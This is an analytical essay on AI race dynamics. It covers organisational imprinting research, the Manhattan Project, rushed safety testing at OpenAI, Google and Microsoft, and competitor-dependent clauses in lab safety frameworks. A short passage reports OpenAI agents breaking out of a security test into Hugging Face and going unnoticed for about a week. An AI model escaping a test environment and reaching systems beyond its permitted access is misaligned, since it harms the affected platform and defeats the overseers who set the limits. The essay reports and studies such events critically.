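Trust and enmity depend on what people believe, so what leaders say about their rivals can change how dangerous the race is. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguish the risks of a real race from the risks of describing AI development as one. They warn that the description could encourage people to neglect safety and governance, and look for ways to talk about AI that would promote cooperation. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, also questions the description, but on the grounds that going fast "is not clearly good, even selfishly".

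US officials have used the idea of a race to argue for taking risks. Lawfare reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Companies use the idea too. In 2017, Sam Altman asked US intelligence officials for billions of dollars in public money for OpenAI, arguing that China had already started an "AGI Manhattan Project", according to a New Yorker report cited in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. One official later concluded that this was only a sales pitch. Altman had used similar language about Google two years earlier, when he proposed OpenAI to Musk.

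Transformer argues that China's government has never joined the race that American companies describe. Its main AI strategy aims to spread AI through the economy and doesn't mention AGI, and it has not gathered the country's computing power for a single project. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, so American labs do have Chinese rivals, even if those companies spend far less.

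Ó hÉigeartaigh now calls the race for a decisive advantage over China a "dangerous fiction" that could become true if enough people act on it. This is plausible, because in the models a country or company that expects its rival to race has good reason to race itself. There is little evidence that this has already happened, though a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai in summer 2025 said that a new US government plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. The plan, published just before the conference, opened by declaring a race for global dominance.

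## Do founding purposes last in other organisations?

In the race models, each team has a fixed level of enmity, but a real lab hires hundreds or thousands of people who took no part in its founders' quarrels. Sociologists call it imprinting when features set at an organisation's founding persist after conditions change.

### What gets imprinted

Arthur Stinchcombe introduced the idea in *Social Structure and Organizations* (1965). He noticed that organisations founded in the same period tend to look alike decades later, because their founders built them with the workers, money and ideas available at the time. He thought an old structure might survive because it still worked best, because people with a stake in it defended it, or because the organisation faced too little competition to be harmed by keeping it. AI labs face plenty of competition, so their founding habits can last only if they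 work well or people inside defend them.

*Imprinting* (Marquis and Tilcsik, 2013) narrowed the definition to cases in which outside influences shape an organisation unusually easily during a short sensitive period, and the organisation keeps the resulting features when its surroundings change. Founding is one such period, but later upheavals can also be sensitive periods. DeepMind's sale in 2014 and its merger with Google Brain in 2023 would both qualify. Including later periods makes the theory more realistic but harder to refute, since a new sensitive period can explain almost any change in an organisation's character.

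The German optics company Zeiss is an extreme example of a founding purpose lasting. Its founder, Carl Zeiss, insisted on high precision from 1846 and wanted to design microscopes from scientific principles instead of by trial and error. In 1945 the company lost its patent documents and technical drawings, and the US Army moved 77 of the company's most important staff to the west. The staff had brought the habit with them, and the company they started there resumed designing instruments the same way. Designing this way also produced good microscopes, so keeping the habit required no sacrifice.

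Theorists expected purposes to be even harder to change than habits. In 1984 Hannan and Freeman ranked an organisation's mission as its most rigid feature, ahead of its form of authority, its core technology and its marketing. But most of the statistical evidence is about how companies manage people.

### The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies

In the mid-1990s, researchers at Stanford began interviewing the founders of young technology companies in Silicon Valley. *The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996) reported on the first 100 companies and found that founders' early ideas about employment shaped which personnel policies the companies adopted, and when. The sample later grew to more than 170 companies, nearly all at most ten years old and each with at least ten employees.

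The researchers asked each founder whether they had had "an organizational model or blueprint in mind", and asked the current chief executive a similar question about the present. They sorted the answers by what kept employees at the company, how it chose them and how it controlled their work. Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, give the results for 156 companies:

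| Model | Why people stay | Whom the company hires | What controls the work | Founders | Later chief executives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Interesting work | People with the skills it needs now | Colleagues and culture | 49 | 37 |
| Star | Interesting work | People with long-term potential | Professional standards | 13 | 7 |
| Commitment | Attachment to the company | People who fit the culture | Colleagues and culture | 11 | 10 |
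| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | People with the skills it needs now | Formal rules | 8 | 26 |
| Autocracy | Pay | People with the skills it needs now | The boss | 5 | 5 |
| None of these | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | 70 | 71 |

Of the 86 companies that started with one of the five models, 46 still had it when the researchers visited. Twelve of the 49 that started with the engineering model had become bureaucracies. Eleven companies had lost a star or commitment model, and four had gained one. All four had started without a clear model.

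Hannan and colleagues followed 154 companies until June 2001, by which time 28 had failed. They found that changing a company's model roughly tripled the rate of failure. Hiring an outsider as chief executive made no clear difference if the model stayed the same. Among 42 companies that went public, the market value of those that had changed their model without bringing in an outsider grew about 5 percent a month more slowly. Changing the model had no significant effect on whether a company went public.

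The departure of early employees may explain part of the damage. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) used turnover figures from 101 companies and found that more people left when the model changed, especially those who had been there longest. It estimates that changing all three parts of the model added about 4 percentage points to annual turnover. That seems too low, because the paper's equation predicts the square root of turnover. Squaring the results gives a rise from about 7 percent a year to 21 percent.

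Even ordinary turnover shrinks the founding generation. Baron and colleagues calculate that 43 percent of an original group would remain after six years at the sample's average turnover of 13 percent a year, and only 16 percent would remain at 26 percent a year.

The researchers relied on founders' memories and could not date the changes, so some companies may have changed their model because they were already in trouble. Hannan and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only failures that came after the companies entered the sample, but they could not rule out hidden trouble that caused both the change and the failure. The study also measured how companies treated their staff, so a company could count as keeping its commitment model even if it had abandoned the purpose its staff had committed to.

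### Culture without the founders

Larger companies show similar persistence. In *Set in Stone*, Li, Liu and colleagues scored 6,917 listed companies on how their managers talked about innovation, integrity, quality, respect and teamwork in calls with investors from 2002 to 2021. Lasting differences between companies accounted for 86 percent of the variation in scores, and differences between chief executives for 13 percent. A company's score when it went public predicted its later scores even after the founders had left the top job and the board, though the effect then faded somewhat over time.

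Company cultures seem to last partly because of how companies select chief executives. Li and colleagues inferred executives' values from the national origin of their surnames, and found that companies tended to appoint people whose values matched the existing culture. Executives who did not match were more likely to leave within three years. Surnames are a crude guide to a person's values, and the culture scores came from calls with investors, which mostly show how managers want to sound. But the scores also persisted when the researchers used employees' reviews.

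Founders also carry over parts of their former employers' culture. Ahn and Greve (2025), in *Cultural Spawning*, found this by comparing employees' reviews of American technology start-ups with reviews of the founders' former employers. Founders carried over more if they had worked for the employer for a long time or if its culture was unusual. *Falling Not Far from the Tree* reports that a start-up shares almost 10 percent more practices with its founders' old employer than with other established companies. So a lab whose founders left OpenAI in protest may still have picked up much of OpenAI's way of working.

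### Purposes on paper

An organisation can keep its official purpose while acting on something else. Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) argues that organisations adopt policies and offices partly because funders, regulators and the public expect them to. If a policy would get in the way of daily work, staff leave it officially in place but work around it, and managers avoid checking too closely. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. DeepMind's ethics board might be an example, though it may instead have had nothing it needed to stop.

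Mission drift is a gradual change in what an organisation does. Researchers have studied it mainly in social enterprises, which sell goods or services to support a social purpose. Microfinance lenders, for example, exist to make small loans to poor people, but larger loans to richer customers are cheaper to manage. In *Microfinance Mission Drift?*, Mersland and Strøm (2010) followed 379 lenders in 74 countries over 11 years and found that the average loan had not grown. Drift is therefore not inevitable, even when it would be profitable.

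*Harnessing Productive Tensions in Hybrid Organizations* (Battilana et al., 2015) connects drift with imprinting through a study of French enterprises that employ the long-term unemployed. Enterprises whose founders had put the social mission first were better at fulfilling it but also less productive, which partly cancelled the benefit. A safety-minded lab could face the same problem if its caution left it with less money for research and less influence over other labs.

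Legal form appears to be a weak safeguard for a company's founding purpose. Most states that allow benefit corporations require them to publish an annual report on their public benefit. In *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), the law professor J. Haskell Murray looked for these reports from 100 such companies and found that fewer than 10 percent had complied. Many of the companies were small, and some may have served their purpose without writing about it. Still, if most of them skipped a report that costs little to produce, the law probably put little pressure on decisions that would cost them more.

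Studies of nonprofits that became for-profit companies give mixed results. Joynt, Orav and Jha (2014, *JAMA*) compared 237 American hospitals that converted with 631 similar hospitals that did not. Profit margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the converted hospitals and 0.4 at the others. Death rates at the converted hospitals did not worsen relative to the others, and the converted hospitals did not treat a smaller share of poor patients. Dafny (2019), in *Does It Matter if Your Health Insurer Is For-Profit?*, studied conversions by Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers in 11 states and found that premiums rose where the converting insurer had a large market share.

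The hospital result could mean that the original purpose survived conversion, or that nonprofit hospitals were already run much like businesses and had little left to change. Outsiders can count deaths and compare premiums, but they have no equivalent measure of how careful an AI lab is, so a similar change at a lab would be easier to miss.

### The Manhattan Project after Germany

Refugee physicists prompted Einstein to warn President Roosevelt in 1939 that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The US Army took charge of the American bomb project in 1942, and by 1944 more than 100,000 people were working on it.

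Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project from Liverpool in 1944, while his wife and family were still in occupied Poland. In a 1985 article quoted in *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (2005), he recalled convincing himself that the Allies needed a bomb only to deter Germany from using one. "My scenario never envisaged that we should use it," he wrote, "not even against the Germans."

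Rotblat recalls in *Joseph Rotblat* that he came to doubt Germany could build an atomic bomb, but stayed on the Manhattan Project because he "could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut". Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had given up long before, decided that his presence was "no longer justified", and resigned. In *Retrospective*, an obituary in Science, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail.

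*Rotblat* (2009) reports that security officers had compiled a thick dossier accusing him of spying. The authorities almost stopped him from leaving and told him not to discuss his reasons, according to Digital Commonwealth's summary of an interview with him. His colleagues therefore could not learn from him that he had quit because the project's original justification was gone.

Work on the atomic bomb sped up after Germany surrendered in May 1945. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, later testified that his staff never worked harder than between the surrender and the use of the bomb. In July, 70 scientists in Chicago signed a petition urging the president not to use it on Japan without first publishing surrender terms and giving Japan a chance to accept them. In August, the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

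Rotblat asked colleagues why they had stayed. The most common answer was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others agreed with him but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists on the project had no moral qualms. His account is a dissenter's recollection from four decades later, but there is no doubt that nearly everyone stayed.

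Fear of Germany explains why the Manhattan Project began and why some scientists joined, but not why it continued. By 1945 the project had a nearly finished weapon, expensive factories and a different enemy. Nobody had made the work conditional on the German threat, and the scientists who cared about that threat did not control the project. The government may also have had other aims from the start. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist on the project, came to suspect that stopping Hitler had not been the real objective. If he was right, the people in charge had never shared that aim, so their purpose had not drifted.

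A company differs from the bomb project in several ways. The scientists worked under military secrecy in wartime, so unlike OpenAI's staff, they could not protest in public or leave to start a rival project. The government paid for all of their work, while a lab has to keep persuading investors and customers. No AI lab has yet seen its feared rival drop out. Google still builds frontier models, so OpenAI's founders have not faced Rotblat's choice. Altman's 2015 proposal for a "Manhattan Project for AI" did not cover what the lab should do if Google stopped being a threat.

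### What should last in an AI lab

This research suggests that a lab's ways of hiring and working should last longest, especially under its founders. In the Stanford turnover data, 57 percent of companies still run by a founder had kept every part of the original employment model, compared with 23 percent of those run by someone else. If a lab changes its employment model, its longest-serving staff should be the most likely to leave.

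Imprinting would preserve incautious habits as readily as cautious ones. At OpenAI, it would preserve the founders' habit of responding to worries about Google by pursuing growth, as well as any habit of careful testing. People who left to found other labs could have taken both habits with them.

Voting rights and board seats should also last, because the people who hold them usually have to agree to give them up. Anthropic's trust has powers of this kind. But people can hold a formal power and still be unable to use it effectively. For example, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, but he was reinstated within days.

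Labs will probably abandon promises that get in the way of funding first, most likely during a large fundraising round, a restructuring or a merger. DeepMind's ban on military use fits this pattern, and OpenAI's conversion from a nonprofit is another case to test it against. Labs will probably keep a promise to publish a safety policy longer than a promise to delay a profitable model.

A lab will probably keep the wording of its mission whether or not it still acts on it. Investors, recruits and officials have come to expect that wording, and the lab gains little by deleting a sentence that doesn't restrict what it does.

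## Does competition change testing and release decisions?

AI companies seldom admit to rushing a safety test because of a competitor. Outsiders have to infer the reason from launch dates, leaked messages and what employees tell reporters, then compare it with the company's own explanation.

### Microsoft and Google after ChatGPT

Google had a capable chatbot model, LaMDA, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but had let the public try it only in limited demonstrations. That December, Jeff Dean told staff that Google had to be more careful than a start-up because it had more reputation to lose, CNBC reported. Meanwhile, managers declared a "code red" over ChatGPT and soon created a faster track for product reviews, according to the New York Times.

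Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft presented a new version of its Bing search engine that ran on an OpenAI model. Bloomberg reported in April that Google employees who tested Bard had called it "a pathological liar", and that Jen Gennai, who led the company's work on responsible innovation, had overruled a risk evaluation that found the chatbot wasn't ready. Gennai replied that she had passed the reviewers' concerns to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch.

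Microsoft was more open about its motive. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance". The New York Times reported that a Microsoft executive had written in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things they could fix later. Within days of the launch, Bing's chatbot was insulting users and had declared its love for a journalist. On 17 February, Microsoft capped conversations at five questions, explaining that long sessions confused the model.

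This is unusually good evidence that competition changed release decisions, because at the time executives at both companies linked their plans to a competitor. The damage was mostly embarrassment, and Microsoft could fix much of it later. A developer could not do the same if its model helped someone make a biological weapon.

### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post, citing three sources, reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the date in advance and that the safety team had one week to run a new set of tests for catastrophic risks. Before the tests began, OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party. "We basically failed at the process," one source told the Post. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* summarises the report, and the Sun Journal reprinted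 it.

A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, agreed that the schedule had compressed the testing. "This [was] just not the best way to do it," the employee said, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*. OpenAI's spokesperson acknowledged that the launch was stressful but denied cutting corners, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*.

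These accounts are better evidence that OpenAI rushed than of why it did. The Wall Street Journal gave a reason that September, when it reported that executives had wanted to launch before Google's conference. It also reported that a later analysis found the model exceeded OpenAI's internal limit for persuasiveness. No known disaster followed, but the party invitations suggest that managers did not expect the tests to change the date, and tests can protect the public only if a bad result can delay the launch.

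### From months to days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its 2023 release, but sometimes less than a week with newer models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One current tester said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

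A short test can miss dangers that take time to find. Someone who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, told the newspaper that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are", and OpenAI said that automated tests had made testing more efficient.

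The comparison with GPT-4 is not entirely fair, because GPT-4 came from a large new training run, while OpenAI could produce many of its 2025 models by training existing ones further. OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published four days after the newspaper report, that it could now release better models "more often than ever" and needed tests that could keep up. It planned to run automated tests on every covered model, and longer expert studies when its safety advisers asked for them.

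That explains why OpenAI wanted faster tests, but not why it had to release each model as soon as it was ready. The Financial Times' sources attributed the hurry to competition, and City AM named Google, Meta and xAI as the competitors. In January, Altman had responded to a strong model from the Chinese company DeepSeek by writing that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", which gives this view some support.

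### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a safety report for it until 16 April. It had promised at a summit in Seoul the year before to be open about how it tests its most capable models. Google told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available.

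Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told the same outlet that Google was launching models more often to keep up with a fast-moving industry. Her statement connects competition to the pace of releases, but it doesn't show that Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro less, since a company can finish its tests and still be slow to write them up. Still, customers could use the model for three weeks before outsiders could check the tests. Google had also excused Bard's early release by calling it an experiment.

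### Cases of restraint

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 and released only a small version, citing the risk that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two graduate students had built and published their own copy, which reduced the benefit of waiting.

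Critics suspected a publicity stunt, and the announcement did attract a lot of attention. OpenAI created its for-profit company a month later, and in 2020 it sold access to GPT-3 instead of publishing it, so it may also have had a commercial reason to keep a model private. But in 2019 OpenAI had no product to sell and no competitor close enough to overtake it. It lost little by holding GPT-2 back for nine months, so the episode is only weak evidence of how it would behave under competitive pressure.

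Anthropic gave up more in 2022 when it held back its first version of Claude and lost the chance to launch before ChatGPT. Commercial reasons could explain this decision too, because the company had few staff and little computing power to serve the public. But a young company that needs investors usually gains from being first with a popular product, and Anthropic had far less reputation to protect than Google. The main weakness of this example is that it depends on Dario Amodei's later account of his reasons.

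Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model was so good at hacking that in April 2026 the company gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software. In June, Anthropic released a safer version for general use, and its head of product management, Dianne Penn, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

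The restriction helped Anthropic commercially by drawing attention to the model's capabilities, making the model harder for competitors to copy, and saving computing power. Anthropic also had a lead. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. As in the race model, a lab with a large lead has room to be careful, so a two-month restriction doesn't show what Anthropic would have done if a competitor had been a week behind.

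OpenAI's delay of its Astra model that summer is a harder test, because Anthropic had already released its own powerful model. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a security test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI took about a week to notice, according to *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* (杨). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had tools that could have detected the break-in but was not using them on that model, because it had underestimated the model's abilities.

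On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a different model, had "Critical" hacking ability. Its framework uses this term for a model that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company did next:

- It paused one stage of training, reinforcement learning, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
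- It put its largest planned run of such training on hold.
- It kept many Astra experiments paused until they could move to more secure systems.
- It required monitoring that used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public, so this was a bad time to fall behind. According to 杨, Altman said getting safety right mattered more than any company's momentum.

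OpenAI also had selfish reasons to slow down. Another break-in could have brought lawsuits and driven away customers, and California did sue over the first one in November, the Los Angeles Times reported. OpenAI's framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, so carrying on as before would have broken a published rule. OpenAI let some Astra training continue under tighter controls, which complied with the rule only if they met a standard that the framework had left OpenAI to write.

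The delay was fairly short. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, which also describes stronger safeguards for the model's release. By October, according to AFP, members of the public were using GPT-6 Astra to decipher old letters. Still, OpenAI lost time while a strong competitor pressed ahead, which is evidence that competition doesn't always override safety concerns.

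The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI wrote its competitors into its safety rules in April 2025. Section 4.3 of its framework covers the case in which another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability "without instituting comparable safeguards". If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires for that type of capability, on three conditions:

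- OpenAI judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support this.

The reasoning is about marginal risk, the risk that one more release adds. If anyone can already use a competitor's unprotected model to design a weapon, strict safeguards on OpenAI's own model prevent less harm, but they still take time and drive away customers.

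Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, read the clause as allowing OpenAI to release a critical-risk model if a competitor had already released a similar one. They contrast this with its earlier promise not to release anything above "medium" risk, and quote the physicist Max Tegmark's warning of a race to the bottom. They slightly overstate the contrast, because the earlier limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. The 2025 version also requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the danger, but it gives OpenAI more room to decide what is sufficient.

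The conditions prevent one kind of downward spiral. If two labs had the same clause, neither could use it to become less careful than the other. But the third condition lets the least careful lab set the minimum. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 1, OpenAI's are at 0.9, and a competitor releases a dangerous model with safeguards of 0.2. OpenAI could drop to 0.3 and still meet the condition. Only the first condition would then restrain it, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that one. Its Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

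OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause, which would have required it to announce the change. It instead announced stricter safeguards for Astra. Anthropic's earlier release of a similar model would not have met the test, because Anthropic had restricted access and added protections. A competitor's conduct can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. Under another part of the framework, the advisory group must consider "the baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI does not have to announce separately when this changes the result.

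Google DeepMind has a looser provision. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it wrote that some precautions do little for society unless every relevant developer takes them, and that its own adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Google did not require itself to confirm what a competitor had done, announce a change or stay more careful than the competitor. It has not announced using the provision, but outsiders could easily miss it if it did. Anthropic has also made commitments that depend on what competitors do.

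Laws limit how far a lab can relax its rules when a competitor behaves badly. OpenAI can change its *Preparedness Framework* in that situation, but it must still comply with a California law and European rules. In 2026, it published a companion policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet those obligations. This policy covers incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage, while the *Preparedness Framework* covers thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

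### From Google to China

OpenAI's founders initially worried about Google. On 21 July 2017, Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a news article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and called it "maybe another reason to change course".

Eight days earlier, Brockman had texted Shivon Zilis that Musk thought a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure, and that he and Sutskever agreed, according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. They had already begun to favour a company when China became "another" argument for one.

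By 2024, China was the main rival in OpenAI's public case. In a Washington Post article that July, Altman presented a choice between AI led by democracies and AI that authoritarian governments use to expand their power. He has since repeated it before Congress, according to Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch*. The companies attached different requests to the same rival:

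| Date | Who | What they asked for or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | Brockman, in private | A for-profit company, then a government project |
| July 2024 | Altman, in the Washington Post | Better security, more data centres and power plants, and a clear export policy |
| March 2025 | OpenAI, to the White House | The right to train on copyrighted work, and relief from state AI laws |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, to the White House | Tighter controls on chip exports, government tests of AI models, and more electricity |
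| October 2025 | OpenAI, to the White House | 100 gigawatts of new power capacity a year |

Most of OpenAI's requests would have helped it grow or freed it from rules, regardless of what China did. Anthropic's request for government tests would have burdened Anthropic itself, which makes it better evidence of concern about safety. Its request for tighter export controls is more ambiguous, because the controls hold back Chinese competitors and may leave more chips for American companies. Stan reports that Anthropic was still asking for them in July 2026.

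Fear that others will catch up can also support opposite release policies. Anthropic restricted Mythos so that defenders could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI argued that advanced hacking ability would not stay within a few American labs for long, and that trusted people across society should therefore get defensive tools. Both companies expected the ability to spread, so that expectation alone doesn't determine how widely a lab should release a model.

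China comes up much more in the companies' requests to governments than in the known reasons for their release dates. In 2023, Microsoft and Google were reacting to each other and to OpenAI, and in 2024, OpenAI was reacting to Google. The main exception is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which Altman described as an invigorating new competitor rather than a danger to democracy.

### Is commercial pressure enough to explain the haste?

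Commercial pressure explains the haste well without any founding motive. Microsoft had no founding story about dangerous AI, and it hurried at least as much as OpenAI. OpenAI has also sped up in response to close competitors. It reacted to DeepSeek in January 2025, and that December Altman declared his own "code red" after Google released a strong new model. He postponed advertising and other projects so that staff could improve ChatGPT.

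The counterweight motive should have weakened after ChatGPT. Altman and Musk had wanted to stop Google from controlling AGI alone, and by 2023 several strong labs were competing with it. If fear of Google had been driving OpenAI's pace, the company could have slowed down somewhat once it had the lead. Instead it kept going, and its leaders put more emphasis on China as a rival. They may sincerely have thought China more dangerous than Google, but a company that only wanted to stay ahead would have done the same.

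The founding motive may still affect how a lab's managers see their own haste. A manager at Microsoft who shortens a test knows that the company hopes to gain customers, while a manager at a lab founded to keep AI out of the wrong hands can also believe that the public will be safer if the lab wins. That belief could make a short test easier to accept, but none of the employees quoted about GPT-4o or the 2025 tests described their managers reasoning this way.

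Founding motives explain more when developers hold back. Google held back LaMDA to protect its reputation, and OpenAI slowed Astra after a break-in had already damaged OpenAI's reputation. Anthropic had had no such incident by 2022 and had few customers to lose, so its delay of Claude is the decision that commercial pressure explains least well. However, Anthropic had not yet begun to compete for customers, and OpenAI has since complained that a lab can lose ground if it holds back alone, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

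## Did OpenAI's founding commitments constrain it?

Between 2015 and 2023, OpenAI promised to share its research, to stay under a nonprofit's control, to help a careful competitor that was about to reach AGI first, and to spend a fifth of its computing power on safety research. OpenAI gave up little when it made these promises. Most of them later conflicted with its financial interests, its speed or its chief executive's job, and its response to those conflicts is the best test of whether the promises constrained it.

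### Openness

At its launch, OpenAI encouraged its researchers to publish and promised to share any patents with the world. In early tax filings, it also said it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". It dropped that sentence in 2018, as Willison found in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* (2026).

The charter OpenAI published in April 2018 promised less openness. OpenAI wrote that it published most of its research at the time, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". The founders had privately expected this since January 2016, so OpenAI didn't break its word just by becoming more secretive.

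When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at that point. OpenAI's charter had allowed it to withhold dangerous research, but had made no exception for research that might help a competitor catch up.

Competition later pushed OpenAI back toward openness. In January 2025, less than two weeks after DeepSeek released a strong free model, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. That August it published two models that anyone can download, but kept its best ones closed. It also says little about how it makes its models. Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades AI developers, gave OpenAI zero in its *OpenAI Transparency Report* for explaining how it acquired the training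 data for two of its 2025 models, o3 and o4-mini.

### The profit cap and the AGI clause

In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money while the nonprofit kept control. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The cap would matter only if OpenAI became enormously valuable, as it might if it built AGI.

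OpenAI described its cap on shareholder returns as a safety measure. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which it published in February 2023, explained that without the cap, the company might have an incentive to "capture value without bound" and risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous. OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, which, by its own earlier reasoning, gave it more reason to take such risks.

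A second arrangement withheld AGI itself from investors. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft covered only technology developed before AGI, and the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. In October 2025 the companies gave Microsoft rights to models built after AGI, lasting until 2032. They ended the clause altogether in April 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Microsoft stood to lose the most from the clause once AGI was close, and the companies abandoned it in the year that Altman said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI.

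In its tax filing for 2024, OpenAI cut its mission statement to one sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, which removed the word "safely". Its charter had used almost the same sentence, without "safely", since 2018, but critics often cite the change as proof that OpenAI abandoned its mission. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) links the deletion to the restructuring. OpenAI also deleted a phrase describing it as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which had been hard to defend since it took on investors.

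Mission statements are a poor guide to conduct. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all claim to work for humanity's benefit, as Lévesque points out in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), but they have very different legal structures.

### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI promised to give the team, over four years, 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date".

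The promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had already secured by then, so it was smaller than it sounded. If OpenAI's total doubled every year, the team's share would fall from 20 percent in the first year to 2.5 percent in the fourth.

OpenAI still seems to have fallen short. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about six people, that the team never received close to 20 percent and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike resigned that month, writing that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI moved the rest of the team into other groups. Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

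Fortune's sources supported Leike's account, and OpenAI published no figures to rebut it, though Leike had a grievance and soon joined Anthropic. Any chips the team used were unavailable for products, and no investor, court or regulator was asking OpenAI to keep this promise. Two years later OpenAI did accept a large computing bill for safety, to monitor its Astra model, but only after its agents had broken into another company.

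### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's nonprofit board used the board's power to dismiss Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had no shares in the company, and nobody could legally overrule them.

The staff could leave, however, and more than 700 of about 770 signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them all. Many believed in Altman, but they also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. According to the letter, the directors had told managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

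If the directors did say this, the charter supported them. OpenAI had written in it that it would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build safe and beneficial AGI. The mission therefore did not require OpenAI to survive, although the employees' jobs and shares depended on its survival. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

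It's less clear that the dispute was about safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI, attributed it to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, and the new board had good reason to want the matter closed.

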